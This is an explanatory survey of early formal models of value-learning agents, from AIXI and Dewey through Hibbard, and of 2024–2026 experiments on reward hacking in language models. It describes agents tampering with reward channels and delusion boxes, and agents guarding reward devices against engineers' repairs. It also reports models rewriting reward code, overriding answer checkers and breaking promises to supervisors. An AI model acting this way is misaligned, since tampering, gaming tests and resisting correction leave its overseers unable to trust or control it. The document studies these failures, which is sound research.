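# Early formal models of value-learning agents, 2011 to 2016

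## Agents, rewards and utility functions: the background

Value learning is an approach to artificial intelligence in which a machine learns from evidence what it should bring about, instead of having its programmers specify its goal completely. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group commentary on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), compares such a machine to a person who wants to help a friend but does not know what she needs. The helper acts on a best guess while trying to learn more about the friend's situation.

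Dewey (2011) presented a mathematical version of this idea in *Learning what to value*, at a conference on artificial general intelligence in Mountain View, California. Over the next five years a small number of researchers extended it, criticized it and tried to repair it. Most of them worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013), the University of Oxford, the Australian National University or the University of California, Berkeley. Much of their work starts from the same model of an agent, which goes back to AIXI, an idealized agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter.

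### The agent and its environment

An agent, in this picture, is anything with outputs and inputs: a robot, a chess program, a thermostat. Everything else is its environment. The two take turns. At each time step the agent emits an action *a* and the environment returns an observation *o*. After *t* steps the full record of the exchange is the interaction history:

h = (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, aₜ, oₜ)

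The notation follows Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012). Other authors write *y* for actions and *x* or *e* for what the environment returns, but the structure is the same. A policy is a rule that picks the next action for every possible history.

Hibbard treats the environment as a computer program *q* that takes the agent's actions as input and prints observations. The agent does not know which program it faces, so it assigns each candidate a probability ρ(q). These probabilities determine ρ(o | ha), the probability of seeing *o* next if the agent takes action *a* after history *h*. The utility function *u* gives every history a number between 0 and 1.

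Models based on whole histories are more general than textbook models of sequential decisions, which usually assume that the current state of the environment contains everything relevant to what happens next. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that the history-based framework does not make this assumption. An event at step 3 can therefore matter at step 3,000.

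### Updating on evidence

The probability that an agent assigns to a hypothesis before it sees some evidence is the prior, and the probability it assigns afterwards is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(q | h) = P(h | q) × P(q) / P(h)

In words, a hypothesis gains probability to the extent that it made the evidence likelier than the alternatives did.

Suppose a courier robot has a parcel for someone who lives in either the left or the right flat on a landing. The robot's prior probability for the left flat is 0.6. The parcel's label is smudged, and the robot's scanner reads it correctly nine times out of ten, whichever flat is correct. The scanner will report "left" with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, which would raise the probability of the left flat to 0.54 / 0.58, or about 0.93. If the scanner reports "right", the probability of the left flat drops to 0.06 / 0.42,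 or about 0.14.

Before scanning, the robot can work out both possible posteriors. Their average, weighted by the probability of each report, is 0.54 + 0.06 = 0.60, which is exactly the prior. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) gives the general derivation. Multiplying a posterior by the probability of the observation that would produce it gives the probability that the hypothesis and the observation are both true, and adding these products over all possible observations gives the prior probability of the hypothesis. An agent that follows Bayes' rule can therefore expect to learn from an observation, but it cannot expect the observation to raise or lower its probability on average. This property, called conservation of expected evidence, holds automatically for beliefs about facts, but whether it holds for an agent's beliefs about its own goals depends on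 how its designers set up the learning.

### Planning by expected value

To choose an action, the agent works backwards from the possible futures. Two formulas, slightly simplified from Hibbard's, describe the whole procedure:

v(h) = w × u(h) + the largest v(ha) over all actions a

v(ha) = the sum, over all observations o, of ρ(o | ha) × v(hao)

The first equation defines the value of a history as the utility it brings now plus the discounted value of the best action available next. The second defines the value of an action as the average value of the histories it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities. The discount factor *w* usually makes later utility count for less.

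The courier robot has two time steps. In each, it can leave the parcel at the left flat, leave it at the right flat, or scan the label. Utility is 1 in the step when the correct resident confirms receipt and 0 otherwise. A parcel left at the wrong flat is lost. Utility in the second step counts 0.8 times as much as utility in the first.

Leaving the parcel immediately has an expected value of 0.6 at the left flat and 0.4 at the right. Scanning earns nothing in the first step, but the best second action is then to leave the parcel at the flat the scanner reports. This has an expected value of 0.8 × 0.93 ≈ 0.745 after a report of "left" and 0.8 × 0.86 ≈ 0.686 after a report of "right". The value of scanning is the average of these, weighted by the probability of each report. This is 0.58 × 0.745 + 0.42 × 0.686 ≈ 0.72, so the robot scans first.

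Scanning has the higher expected utility because the robot chooses its second action after receiving the report, so different reports can lead to different deliveries. The formulas include no separate reward for curiosity. If utility in the second step were weighted by less than two-thirds, the robot would do better to deliver at once. The same kind of calculation determines whether an agent that is unsure of its goal will stop to ask a person about it.

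### Reinforcement learning and the reward channel

So far *u* could be any function of the history. In reinforcement learning, each observation consists of ordinary information about the world and a number *r*, the reward, and the designer defines the utility of a history as the last reward in it, u(h) = r. An agent that plans with this utility function is a reward maximizer. Everitt and colleagues therefore treat reinforcement learning as a special case of the utility framework. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) uses the same template to define several quite different agents, changing only the utility function and the weights on future steps.

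The reward channel carries the numerical reward to the agent. The reward might come from a sensor, a program that keeps score in a game or a person pressing a button. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, explains that the channel runs in only one direction because people will eventually be the environment, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, observe that the user of such an agent only has to give it reward in proportion to their satisfaction with the results. For example, a judge can give 1 for a win at chess and −1 for a loss without being able to say what makes a position good.

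The reward is a number that reaches the agent through a physical device, and the agent's actions may affect that device. This makes wireheading possible, meaning that the agent can obtain high reward by tampering with the signal.

### AIXI, the idealized reward maximizer

In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter asked what an agent should do if it had unlimited computing power and knew nothing about its environment except that some program could generate it. His answer, AIXI, combines the planning procedure above with a prior that Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s for predicting sequences.

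The prior gives every possible environment program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. A program of 10 bits gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and a program of 20 bits about one in a million. Simple environments therefore start out more probable than complicated ones, in line with Occam's razor, but every computable environment starts with a probability above zero. After each observation, AIXI discards the programs that would have printed something else, and the remaining programs keep their relative weights. This is Bayes' rule applied to programs that either predict the history exactly or are ruled out by it. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over the remaining programs.

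Solomonoff proved that if a sequence comes from any computable probability distribution, predictions made with his prior converge to the true probabilities. The total squared error over an infinite sequence is at most proportional to the length of the shortest program that describes the true distribution. This nearly solves the problem of prediction for an agent that only observes, but an agent that acts has a harder problem because it gathers little evidence about the actions it never tries.

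Hutter stated that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal, but he did not fully prove it. He could show only that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. He also suggested regarding AIXI as optimal by construction, because it maximizes expected reward under its own prior and so no policy can do better by that measure. This guarantees little, as his own example of two environments shows. In both, the first action leads irreversibly either to "heaven", with reward 1 forever, or to "hell", with reward 0 forever, but the action that leads to heaven in one leads to hell in the other. No agent that doesn't initially know which environment it is in can do well in both.

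Later work made AIXI's dependence on its prior look worse. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still calls AIXI a theoretical gold standard for a single agent, but it also describes a "dogmatic prior" that Hutter and Jan Leike constructed in 2015. Under this prior, the agent is nearly certain that any departure from some arbitrary policy will bring zero reward forever. As long as the policy earns a tolerable reward, AIXI follows it forever, even if much better policies exist, and so never learns that this belief is false. Without further assumptions, one can say little more for AIXI than that it is optimal by its own standard.

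AIXI is also uncomputable. Hutter's substitute, which limits candidate programs to length *l* and running time *t*, needs on the order of t × 2ˡ steps, which is impractical even when *l* is modest. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that even finding a policy within a small margin of the best is undecidable. It also gives a near-optimal version that is computable in the limit, meaning that a program can output a series of guesses that eventually settles on a suitable action, although an observer could not be sure that it had settled.

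Nobody can build an incomputable agent, but Ring and Orseau argue that such agents are useful for studying the limits of computable ones, because only incomputable agents can guarantee finding the optimal strategy. They are also useful for studying goals. If AIXI behaves badly in a thought experiment, a shortage of computing power cannot be the reason, so the goal and the prior are the remaining candidates. However, the idealization introduces an important distortion, because AIXI computes its choices from outside the environment, as if no event in the world could reach its code or its sensors. Ring and Orseau call this assumption unrealistic.

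### Writing the utility function by hand, and inferring it instead

If reward is only a stand-in for what people want, programmers could try to write *u* themselves, but the researchers of this period had little hope of that. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, judged it "difficult if not impossible" to specify by hand what a machine should value. A formula includes some of the things people care about and omits others, and a powerful optimizer will push the omitted ones to extremes whenever that raises the score. His example is a proposal that Hibbard made in 2001 and later conceded was flawed, to have a machine maximize positive human emotions as a trained recognizer detects them in faces, voices and posture. The machine would score highest by making enormous numbers of cheap animatronic figures, since the formula contains no term for size or moral worth. Forbidding the figures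 would not help much, because the machine would move on to the next-best option, such as drugging people. Bird and Layzell reported a similar result on a small scale in 2002, when an evolutionary algorithm they had set to design an oscillating circuit turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby machines. Soares's general conclusion rests on the thesis that human values are complex and fragile, which he assumes and does not defend. Everitt and Hutter add a more practical problem, which is that a utility function over states of the world has to take the agent's internal representation of those states as its input, and in a neural network the designers may be unable to read that representation. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, had made much the same point about any model of the world that an agent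 learns from experience.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), is the problem of recovering a reward function from observed behavior, assuming that the behavior is optimal. It belonged to robotics and machine learning, and the first formal models of value learning developed largely separately from it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) brought the two lines of work together by recasting the problem as a game between a person and a robot. In the same year, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) restated several of the open difficulties as research problems for machine learning.

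### Chronology

| Date | Author | Institution | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2011 | de Blanc | Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence | What becomes of a utility function when the agent replaces the model of the world in which its terms had a meaning? |
| August 2011 | Dewey | Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence | How can an agent pursue a goal that it still has to learn? |
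| August 2011 | Ring and Orseau | IDSIA, Lugano; AgroParisTech and INRA, Paris | Which kinds of agents would falsify their own observations if they could? |
| 2012 | Hibbard | University of Wisconsin–Madison | Can a utility function that refers to a learned model of the world prevent self-delusion? |
| 2014 | Bostrom | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | How could people give a superintelligent machine goals they would endorse? |
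| 2015 | Soares | MIRI | How could a machine learn what to value from labeled examples? |
| 2015 | Armstrong | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | When does an agent gain by manipulating the process that sets its values? |
| May 2016 | Everitt and Hutter | Australian National University | Can an agent learn its utility function from rewards without an incentive to tamper with them? |
| June 2016 | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | University of California, Berkeley | How should a person and a robot act when they share a goal that only the person knows? |
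| July 2016 | Taylor and colleagues | MIRI | Which design principles would keep increasingly capable learning systems aligned with their operators' interests? |

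## Why the early papers rejected agents that maximize reward

### Dewey's argument

Dewey built his case against reinforcement learning on an agent that works like AIXI. At time step k, after a history h, the agent takes whichever action a has the highest expected sum of rewards up to some final step m:

expected sum for a = Σ P(future | h, a) × (rₖ + rₖ₊₁ + … + rₘ)

The sum Σ is over every possible continuation of the history. The brackets contain only rewards, so delivering parcels or curing a disease doesn't affect the agent's choice unless it changes the rewards the agent expects.

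A designer can still get useful work from such an agent by arranging for reward to arrive only when the agent does what people want. The agent then pursues human goals only as long as they are the best means to reward, so the designer has to make sure that no plan the agent might find earns more reward without serving those goals. A weak agent may have no better way to earn reward than to do the work, but a more capable agent has more options and will skip the work if one of them brings in more reward. Dewey was writing about "ultraintelligent" machines that repeatedly improve themselves, and the number of such options would keep growing as they did. He concluded that these machines "will often work at cross-purposes to us", and he did not think that designing the rewards more carefully would help.

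Suppose the courier robot earns an average of 0.8 units of reward per time step by delivering parcels. It could instead spend 50 steps, without reward, taking control of the device that sends the reward, and then receive 1 unit per step. Over T steps, deliveries bring 0.8T and tampering brings T − 50. If the robot plans fewer than 250 steps ahead, it does better to deliver parcels. If it plans 1,000 steps ahead, deliveries bring 800 and tampering brings 950. A robot may therefore behave well only because its horizon is short, and start tampering if its designers lengthen the horizon enough.

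Dewey also pointed out that such an agent does not stop once it controls its reward, because the sum it maximizes runs to step m. Suppose there is a 20% chance that engineers will repair the device halfway through the remaining 950 steps and cut off the reward. The robot then expects to lose 0.2 × 475 = 95 units. Anything that makes the repair less likely raises the expected total, and working to prevent it doesn't reduce the robot's reward, which no longer depends on how it spends its time. The robot therefore has reason to guard the device, stockpile energy and spare parts, and keep people away.

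Hibbard traces the term "wireheading" to experiments by Olds and Milner in 1954, in which rats neglected eating in order to activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centers. Unlike those rats, which harmed only themselves, an agent that maximizes its reward over a long future would secure the resources it needs to keep running, in competition with everyone else who needs them.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) gives a short proof of the central step. It assumes that the agent can always tamper to get the maximum reward of 1, while honest work yields at most some r below 1 per step. With a discount factor w, tampering forever is worth 1 + w + w² + …, or 1/(1 − w). Working for one step and then doing whatever is best is worth at most r + w/(1 − w). Tampering is therefore better by at least 1 − r, whatever the discount factor. The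 proof is short because its assumptions are strong. Tampering sacrifices no reward, always succeeds and is available in every state, whereas the courier robot needed 50 steps first.

Later work also narrowed Dewey's conclusion. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues worked out when a reinforcement learning agent has an instrumental goal of tampering with its reward, meaning that tampering would help it get something else it is pursuing. They also proposed design principles that remove this goal. One is to have the agent judge possible futures by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by rewriting the function. Such an agent still learns by reinforcement, but it does not maximize whatever signal it will receive. It resembles the agents with a fixed utility function that Dewey proposed as an alternative.

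### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau generalized the problem beyond reward in a paper for the same conference. The encyclopedia entry *Delusion Box* attributes a forerunner of this idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, who had argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and so escape the training its users intended.

The delusion box is a device that sits between the world and the agent's sensors. Each action has two parts, a = ⟨d, aᵉ⟩. The inner environment, meaning the world apart from the box, receives aᵉ and returns an observation oᵉ. The box then runs the program d on that observation, and the agent sees

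o = d(oᵉ)

At the start, d leaves everything unchanged. The agent does not know in advance that its actions have two parts, but it can find out by experiment. P(DB) is the probability the agent assigns to the box existing.

For a reward maximizer the best program is obvious. It replaces the reward in each observation with 1 and passes on the rest. Using the box has an expected value of at least P(DB), even if the agent gets nothing when the box turns out not to exist. Let r̄ be the average reward the agent expects from honest work in a world with a box. Leaving the box alone is then worth at most P(DB) × r̄ + (1 − P(DB)), even if the agent would get perfect reward in a world without one. Using the box is certainly better when

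P(DB) > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that expects 0.5 from honest work will use the box by the time P(DB) passes two-thirds. If it expects 0.9, the threshold is about 0.91. Since both estimates are as unfavorable to the box as possible, the agent may well start using it earlier.

The goal-seeking agent has no reward channel. It gets a utility of 1, once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose the courier robot's goal is a single observation, seeing a confirmation of receipt, and an honest delivery takes six steps. The delivery is worth 2⁻⁶, while programming the box to display the confirmation is worth P(DB) × 2⁻¹, where P(DB) is the probability that the box exists. The robot will use the box once it considers that probability greater than 1/32, a far lower threshold than the reward maximizer's. This flaw comes from defining the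 goal by what the agent sees.

The prediction-seeking agent gets utility for each observation it predicts correctly. Each error rules out environments that hold at least half of the remaining probability, so an agent that gives the true environment a prior of one in a million makes about 20 errors before it learns to predict that environment. But the agent needs fewer errors to learn that some kind of delusion box exists, because all the environments with a box are together more probable than any one of them. Once it knows this, the agent can program the box to show it an endless, perfectly predictable sequence.

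By contrast, the knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can by some distant time step, so it looks for observations it can't predict. It learns very little from the box because it wrote the program and already knows what the program will print. That output could at most confirm that the agent's world contains a box, while real observations could show which of the possible worlds with a box it is in. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent will not use the box consistently, which doesn't rule out occasional use. Their argument covers only an ideal agent that already knows its environment. They expect, but do not prove, that a learning agent would come to behave the same way.

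Hibbard judged the arguments about the other three agents to be incomplete proofs, despite their formal notation. Ring and Orseau had acknowledged this by calling their results "statements" rather than theorems. One gap is that the arguments assume the agent has already explored enough to push P(DB) as high as necessary. An agent with a dogmatic prior of the kind that Leike and Hutter constructed might never try the box. The inequality therefore applies only to a reward maximizer that is already confident the box exists. Hibbard also didn't consider the knowledge-seeking agent a general remedy, because its utility function is so specialized that it can't be given other work. He proposed defining utility in terms of a learned model of the world instead of raw observations.

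To use the box, the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace all their observations, so they can no longer see the world. The reward maximizer needs to falsify only one number and can keep watching the world through the rest of the observation. Ring and Orseau show what it might do with that information by letting the environment rewrite the agent's code. In their simplified case, the agent either keeps its original program or turns into a "simpleton" that always sets its own reward to 0. As long as its code is intact, the optimal agent sets its reward to 1. It therefore receives full reward exactly when its code has survived, and it behaves just like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code. This formalizes, for one special case, Dewey's point about protecting the supply of reward. The goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe place to delude itself, and Ring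 and Orseau suggest that it could make itself safe by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

### Does training produce reward maximizers?

Both papers start from an agent that plans to maximize reward. In practice, reinforcement learning adjusts a neural network in response to reward. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that the resulting network need not be a reward maximizer. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably rather get the reward without completing the task than complete the task without getting the reward. His essay is about policy-gradient methods, which make actions that led to high reward more likely in similar situations. These methods use reward to change the network, but the network itself might not represent reward.

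Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a trash can. At that moment the robot's network is mostly processing trash, cans and arm movements, so the training strengthens those computations. If the robot later works out what the button does, its past training gives it no reason to press the button. It may even have a reason not to, since doing so would train it to press buttons, and less trash would end up in the can.

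Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for reward itself. If the robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favors robots that seek red objects as much as robots that seek reward. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will arrive at a reward-maximizing policy, but only if it takes account of every action, including dangerous ones. A real robot that tried everything would soon destroy itself. Turner accepts that AIXI would wirehead but denies that trained systems become more like AIXI as they improve. If he is right, Dewey's reasoning is valid but applies to few of the machines that people build.

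Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, reach a conclusion close to Dewey's without assuming from the outset that the agent values the signal. Their idealized agent has to learn its goal from what it observes. When people send it a large reward because something in the world is satisfactory, it has to work out what that something was. It could have been the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this, because someone or something sent every reward the agent receives. The agent can test the idea by causing a reward to arrive when nothing else has improved. The argument also assumes, among other things, that the agent loses little by running this test, that it has no strong initial bias against the idea, and that it plans to bring about whatever its rewards indicate. This last assumption is much of what Turner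 disputes.

Other replies address training directly. Some tasks require an agent to discover where reward comes from. For example, an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games can do well only if it finds out what scores points in each game and then does more of it. Training on many such tasks would favor a general habit of looking for the source of reward. A simple training algorithm can also produce a network that learns and plans while it runs, so the simplicity of policy-gradient training doesn't guarantee that the resulting network will be simple.

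The trash example, in which the robot learns about reward late, is hard to apply to language models. They have read about reward and reinforcement learning before their own reinforcement training begins, so training can strengthen reasoning about reward from the start. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analyzed this case, and he has since become less skeptical that such models could come to seek reward. His essay also quotes Quintin Pope's remark that an agent indifferent to reward would probably still want control of the button, to prevent training from changing its values. People could therefore lose control of the reward channel even if Turner is right about what trained agents value.

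### Experiments with language models

Most of the relevant experiments measure reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Wireheading is the special case in which the system interferes with the measurement. Reward hacking alone is weak evidence of what a system is pursuing. For instance, a model that has learned to skip difficult software tests may skip them out of habit, without reasoning about reward.

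In an early test of tampering, Denison and colleagues (2024, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*) trained language models on a series of tasks that the models could game, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave the models access to the code that computed their reward. The models rewrote this code in well under 1% of attempts, though they had never been trained to do so. Retraining them to behave honestly on the easier tasks made tampering rarer but did not eliminate it. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*) reviewed this evidence and rated reward hacking "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence rather than a probability. They noted the low rates and the lack of confirmation under natural conditions. The low rate counts against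 describing these models as reward maximizers, since an agent of Dewey's kind that understood the code and could edit it freely would have done so nearly every time. The experiment does show that training on minor forms of gaming can lead models to tamper with their reward.

Africa and Ting made tampering much easier. They trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to answer questions under three conditions. In the first, the models graded their own answers and the grade was the reward. In the second, they graded themselves but the reward came from an external measure of accuracy. In the third, they did not grade themselves. When Llama graded its own one-sentence news summaries for reward, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under external grading. Its grades exceeded its accuracy by about 0.92 in this condition and by about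 0.55 when the grades had no effect on reward, so much of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic too, but still got 75% of the answers right. The result fits the proof, but it also fits Turner's account, because the training rewarded high grades directly and could have produced them without any planning.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models on small grid puzzles that Leike and colleagues devised in 2017. In one puzzle, the agent earns reward for every tomato plant that looks watered, and one square makes all the plants look watered, much like a delusion box. GPT-5-mini collected an average of 13.26 points of visible reward but only 3.41 on a hidden measure of actual watering. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both. The prompts did not explain the goal or the rewards. The maximum visible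 reward was about 55, so GPT-5-mini was far from fully exploiting the square. When the researchers trained smaller models on other puzzles, the gap between visible and hidden reward widened. They attribute this to the models settling early on a routine that earned fairly high reward and never discovering the safer one. This lack of exploration differs from the problem with Dewey's agent, which goes wrong because it finds too many options.

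Studies of coding and tool use link reinforcement learning to reward hacking more directly. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Qwen2.5-Coder-7B cheated in 4% of attempts before training and in 41% after training on example solutions and then reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B cheated in 3% of attempts after the examples alone and in 17% after reinforcement learning. The models had learned to override the program that checked their answers, but on a different set of coding problems they wrote the expected answers to the visible tests into their code. They had apparently learned to exploit tests in general rather than one particular trick. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares the closely related models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero on identical tasks and finds substantially more reward hacking in R1-Zero, which had undergone further reinforcement learning.

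The problem extends to commercial models. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on text-based games. Most cheated more as the games got harder, and instructions to obey the rules reduced the cheating but did not end it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden set of tests.

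Whether a model tampers with its reward also depends on opportunity. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes experiments in which models could overwrite their own evaluator, with the caveat that ordinary coding systems don't usually allow this. Restricting a model's access to the tests is a simple precaution that, in Dewey's terms, keeps reward tied to the task for as long as the model can't get around the restriction.

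Højmark and colleagues tested whether models act on their beliefs about reward by changing those beliefs. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbook passages. In one copy's documents, the automated grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. Both copies then faced a task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. It matters that the grader and the leadership disagree, because a model might otherwise adopt the grader's preference on the assumption that its developers share it.

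The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. In a separate test of coding style, the grader's preference shifted the behavior of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b by an average of 33 percentage points, and by 86 points in a copy that other researchers had trained to reward-hack. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, reports a far smaller shift for a similarly trained version of Kimi K2.5.

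The o3 results are hard to reconcile with the view that reward only shapes habits and plays no part in a trained model's decisions. But they don't meet Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, because breaking the promise completed the task and the test gave the models no occasion to tamper with the grader. Højmark and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval for another purpose, such as avoiding modification. Once out of the grader's reach, a model that wanted only to avoid modification would have no further use for high scores, while one that valued reward for its own sake would still protect its supply of reward, as Dewey predicted.

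## Agents with a fixed utility function

### Dewey's alternative to reward

Dewey's alternative to the reward maximizer changes one term of the planning formula. An observation-utility maximizer compares its actions by

expected utility of a = Σ P(future | h, a) × U(h, a, future)

where the sum again covers every possible continuation of the history up to some final step. U replaces the sum of rewards. The designers write it in advance, and it gives a number to the complete interaction history. The agent needs no reward channel, and U can take account of anything in the record, including the agent's own actions.

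Designers usually care about the world rather than sensor readings, so U has to depend on what the record implies about the world. If the courier robot's designers want parcels to reach the right people, U must reflect how likely it is that a parcel arrived, given the camera images, the scanner reports and the reliability of the sensors. Suppose that in one history the robot carries a parcel to the left flat and then receives a confirmation. In another, it rewires its own receiver and then receives the same confirmation. A sensible U might use a delivery probability of 0.95 for the first history and 0.05 for the second, even though both end with the same observation. The sum of rewards cannot take this difference into account.

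Dewey claimed that this agent would not tamper with its utility function, memories or sensors. It has no reason to rewrite U, because it judges possible futures by its current U. If it rewrote U to give the maximum score for an undelivered parcel, that future would still score badly under the current U. False memories would also lead to low-scoring futures, because a robot that remembers delivering a parcel still in its hold will not deliver it.

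The claim about sensors is weaker, since it holds only for a "properly designed" U. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent also maximizes a fixed function of its history, and it readily uses the delusion box. The reward maximizer is itself an observation-utility maximizer, with a U that adds up rewards. Replacing the rewards with U therefore protects the sensors only to the extent that U distinguishes histories with tampering from those without it. Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, noted that such a function still depends only on what the agent observes. It could penalize actions that look like tampering, but the agent would exploit any flaw in the penalty, so the designers would have to specify it exactly right.

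Curt Welch raised a more basic objection in an online discussion of Dewey's draft in April 2011. He pointed out that one piece of hardware has to calculate the expected utility and another has to pick the actions that make it large. In a physical machine both pieces are part of the environment, so a sufficiently intelligent agent could tamper with the calculator just as it could with a reward button.

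The formula itself gives the agent no motive to do this. It ranks futures by the value U assigns to them now, and a future in which some circuit outputs a larger number contains no more delivered parcels. But a machine built to approximate the formula may not follow it. If the builders make the machine maximize the calculator's future output, Welch is right, and they have built a reward maximizer whose reward channel is inside the machine.

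### Every agent fits the definition

The same draft of Dewey's paper shows how to rewrite any agent as an observation-utility maximizer. For an agent A that chooses the action A(h) after each history h, the utility U is 1 if every action in the history is the one A would have taken, and 0 otherwise. An agent that maximizes U behaves exactly like A, even if A is a thermostat or a robot that drives in circles. Everitt and colleagues use a step-by-step version that gives the agent full utility whenever its latest action agrees with a given policy.

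Knowing only that a machine maximizes some utility function of its history therefore gives no information about what it will do. The construction doesn't explain A's behavior either, because calculating U requires first finding out what A would do, and labeling that action "1" and then choosing it adds nothing. No theorem could show that observation-utility maximizers in general are safe, because every unsafe agent is one of them. Dewey's argument against reward maximizers, by contrast, concerns a motive that all of them share whenever they can gain control of the reward.

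The distinction can still matter in practice because it determines what the designer gets to choose. A designer who writes U can put the goal itself into the agent, whereas a reward maximizer's utility function is already settled, and its designer can only arrange the environment so that reward coincides with good work. Tim Tyler made this point in reply to Welch, adding that an agent rewarded from outside has to reverse-engineer its goal from the signal. For Everitt and colleagues, the main advantage is that U can refer to the agent's actions, so it can treat a confirmation that follows tampering differently from an honest one. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* adopts this kind of design as its picture of advanced AI and sets aside agents that only maximize reward, partly because they may wirehead.

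### Utility computed from a model of the world

Hibbard suggested a way to write a utility function U that detects tampering without listing every form it could take. The agent infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then computes utility from that model. He arrived at the idea by introspection. When his dogs were out of sight, he judged their happiness by his confident belief that they were resting in the kitchen. Films on television give him false observations, but they don't change his picture of the real world because he knows they are make-believe.

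The model is a program with some randomness in it. Given a history h, the agent adopts the single program q that best explains it, meaning the one with the largest value of P(h | q) × ρ(q), where the prior ρ favors short programs. This program has internal states that the agent can't observe directly. If z is a possible sequence of these hidden states, the utility of the history is

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

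The function u_q measures how good the history would be if the hidden states were z, and the sum weights each possibility by its probability. In the courier's case, z might include whether the parcel is in the left flat. If the robot considers this 80% likely and only a delivery to the left flat counts, the utility is 0.8.

The designers write the utility function before the agent learns its model, so they cannot name the model's variables. Instead, they write a specification, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", and provide an algorithm that searches the learned model for a match. The specification could include text, images, sounds or tables of numbers. Until some step M, a separate training function motivates the agent to explore, after which the agent switches to its mature utility function. Hibbard assumes that a suitable matching algorithm exists but does not describe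 one.

### Why the agent declines the delusion box

Hibbard tested the proposal on an environment with three hidden variables, s, r and v, each either 0 or 1. They change at each step as follows:

sₜ = rₜ₋₁ xor vₜ₋₁ with probability 0.99, and the opposite value with probability 0.01

rₜ = sₜ₋₁

vₜ = rₜ₋₁

The expression "x xor y" is 1 if exactly one of x and y is 1, and 0 otherwise. The agent normally observes s and v but never r. One part of its action is a guess, a. Other parts let it replace both observations with values it chooses, which gives it a simple delusion box. Its utility is 1 when its guess equals "the environment variable that is not observed", and 0 otherwise.

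During training the agent has to discover that this third variable exists. Without noise, the two observations usually run through a repeating cycle of seven configurations. Two variables with two values each have only four combinations, so they can't represent every position in the cycle. When the agent uses the box for a few steps and then stops, the observations usually resume at the point they would have reached without the box, which means that something unobserved has stored the position in the cycle. Hibbard wrote a short program that tried 1,458 combinations of simple rules and starting values, and only the true rules reproduced the observed sequence. He presents this part as an argument rather than a proof, because a long run of coincidences could lead the agent to a wrong model.

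Once the agent has the right model, the specification matches r. The agent's expected utility at each step is then the probability that it guesses r correctly. With the box switched off, this probability is 1, because r always equals the previous value of s, which the agent has just seen.

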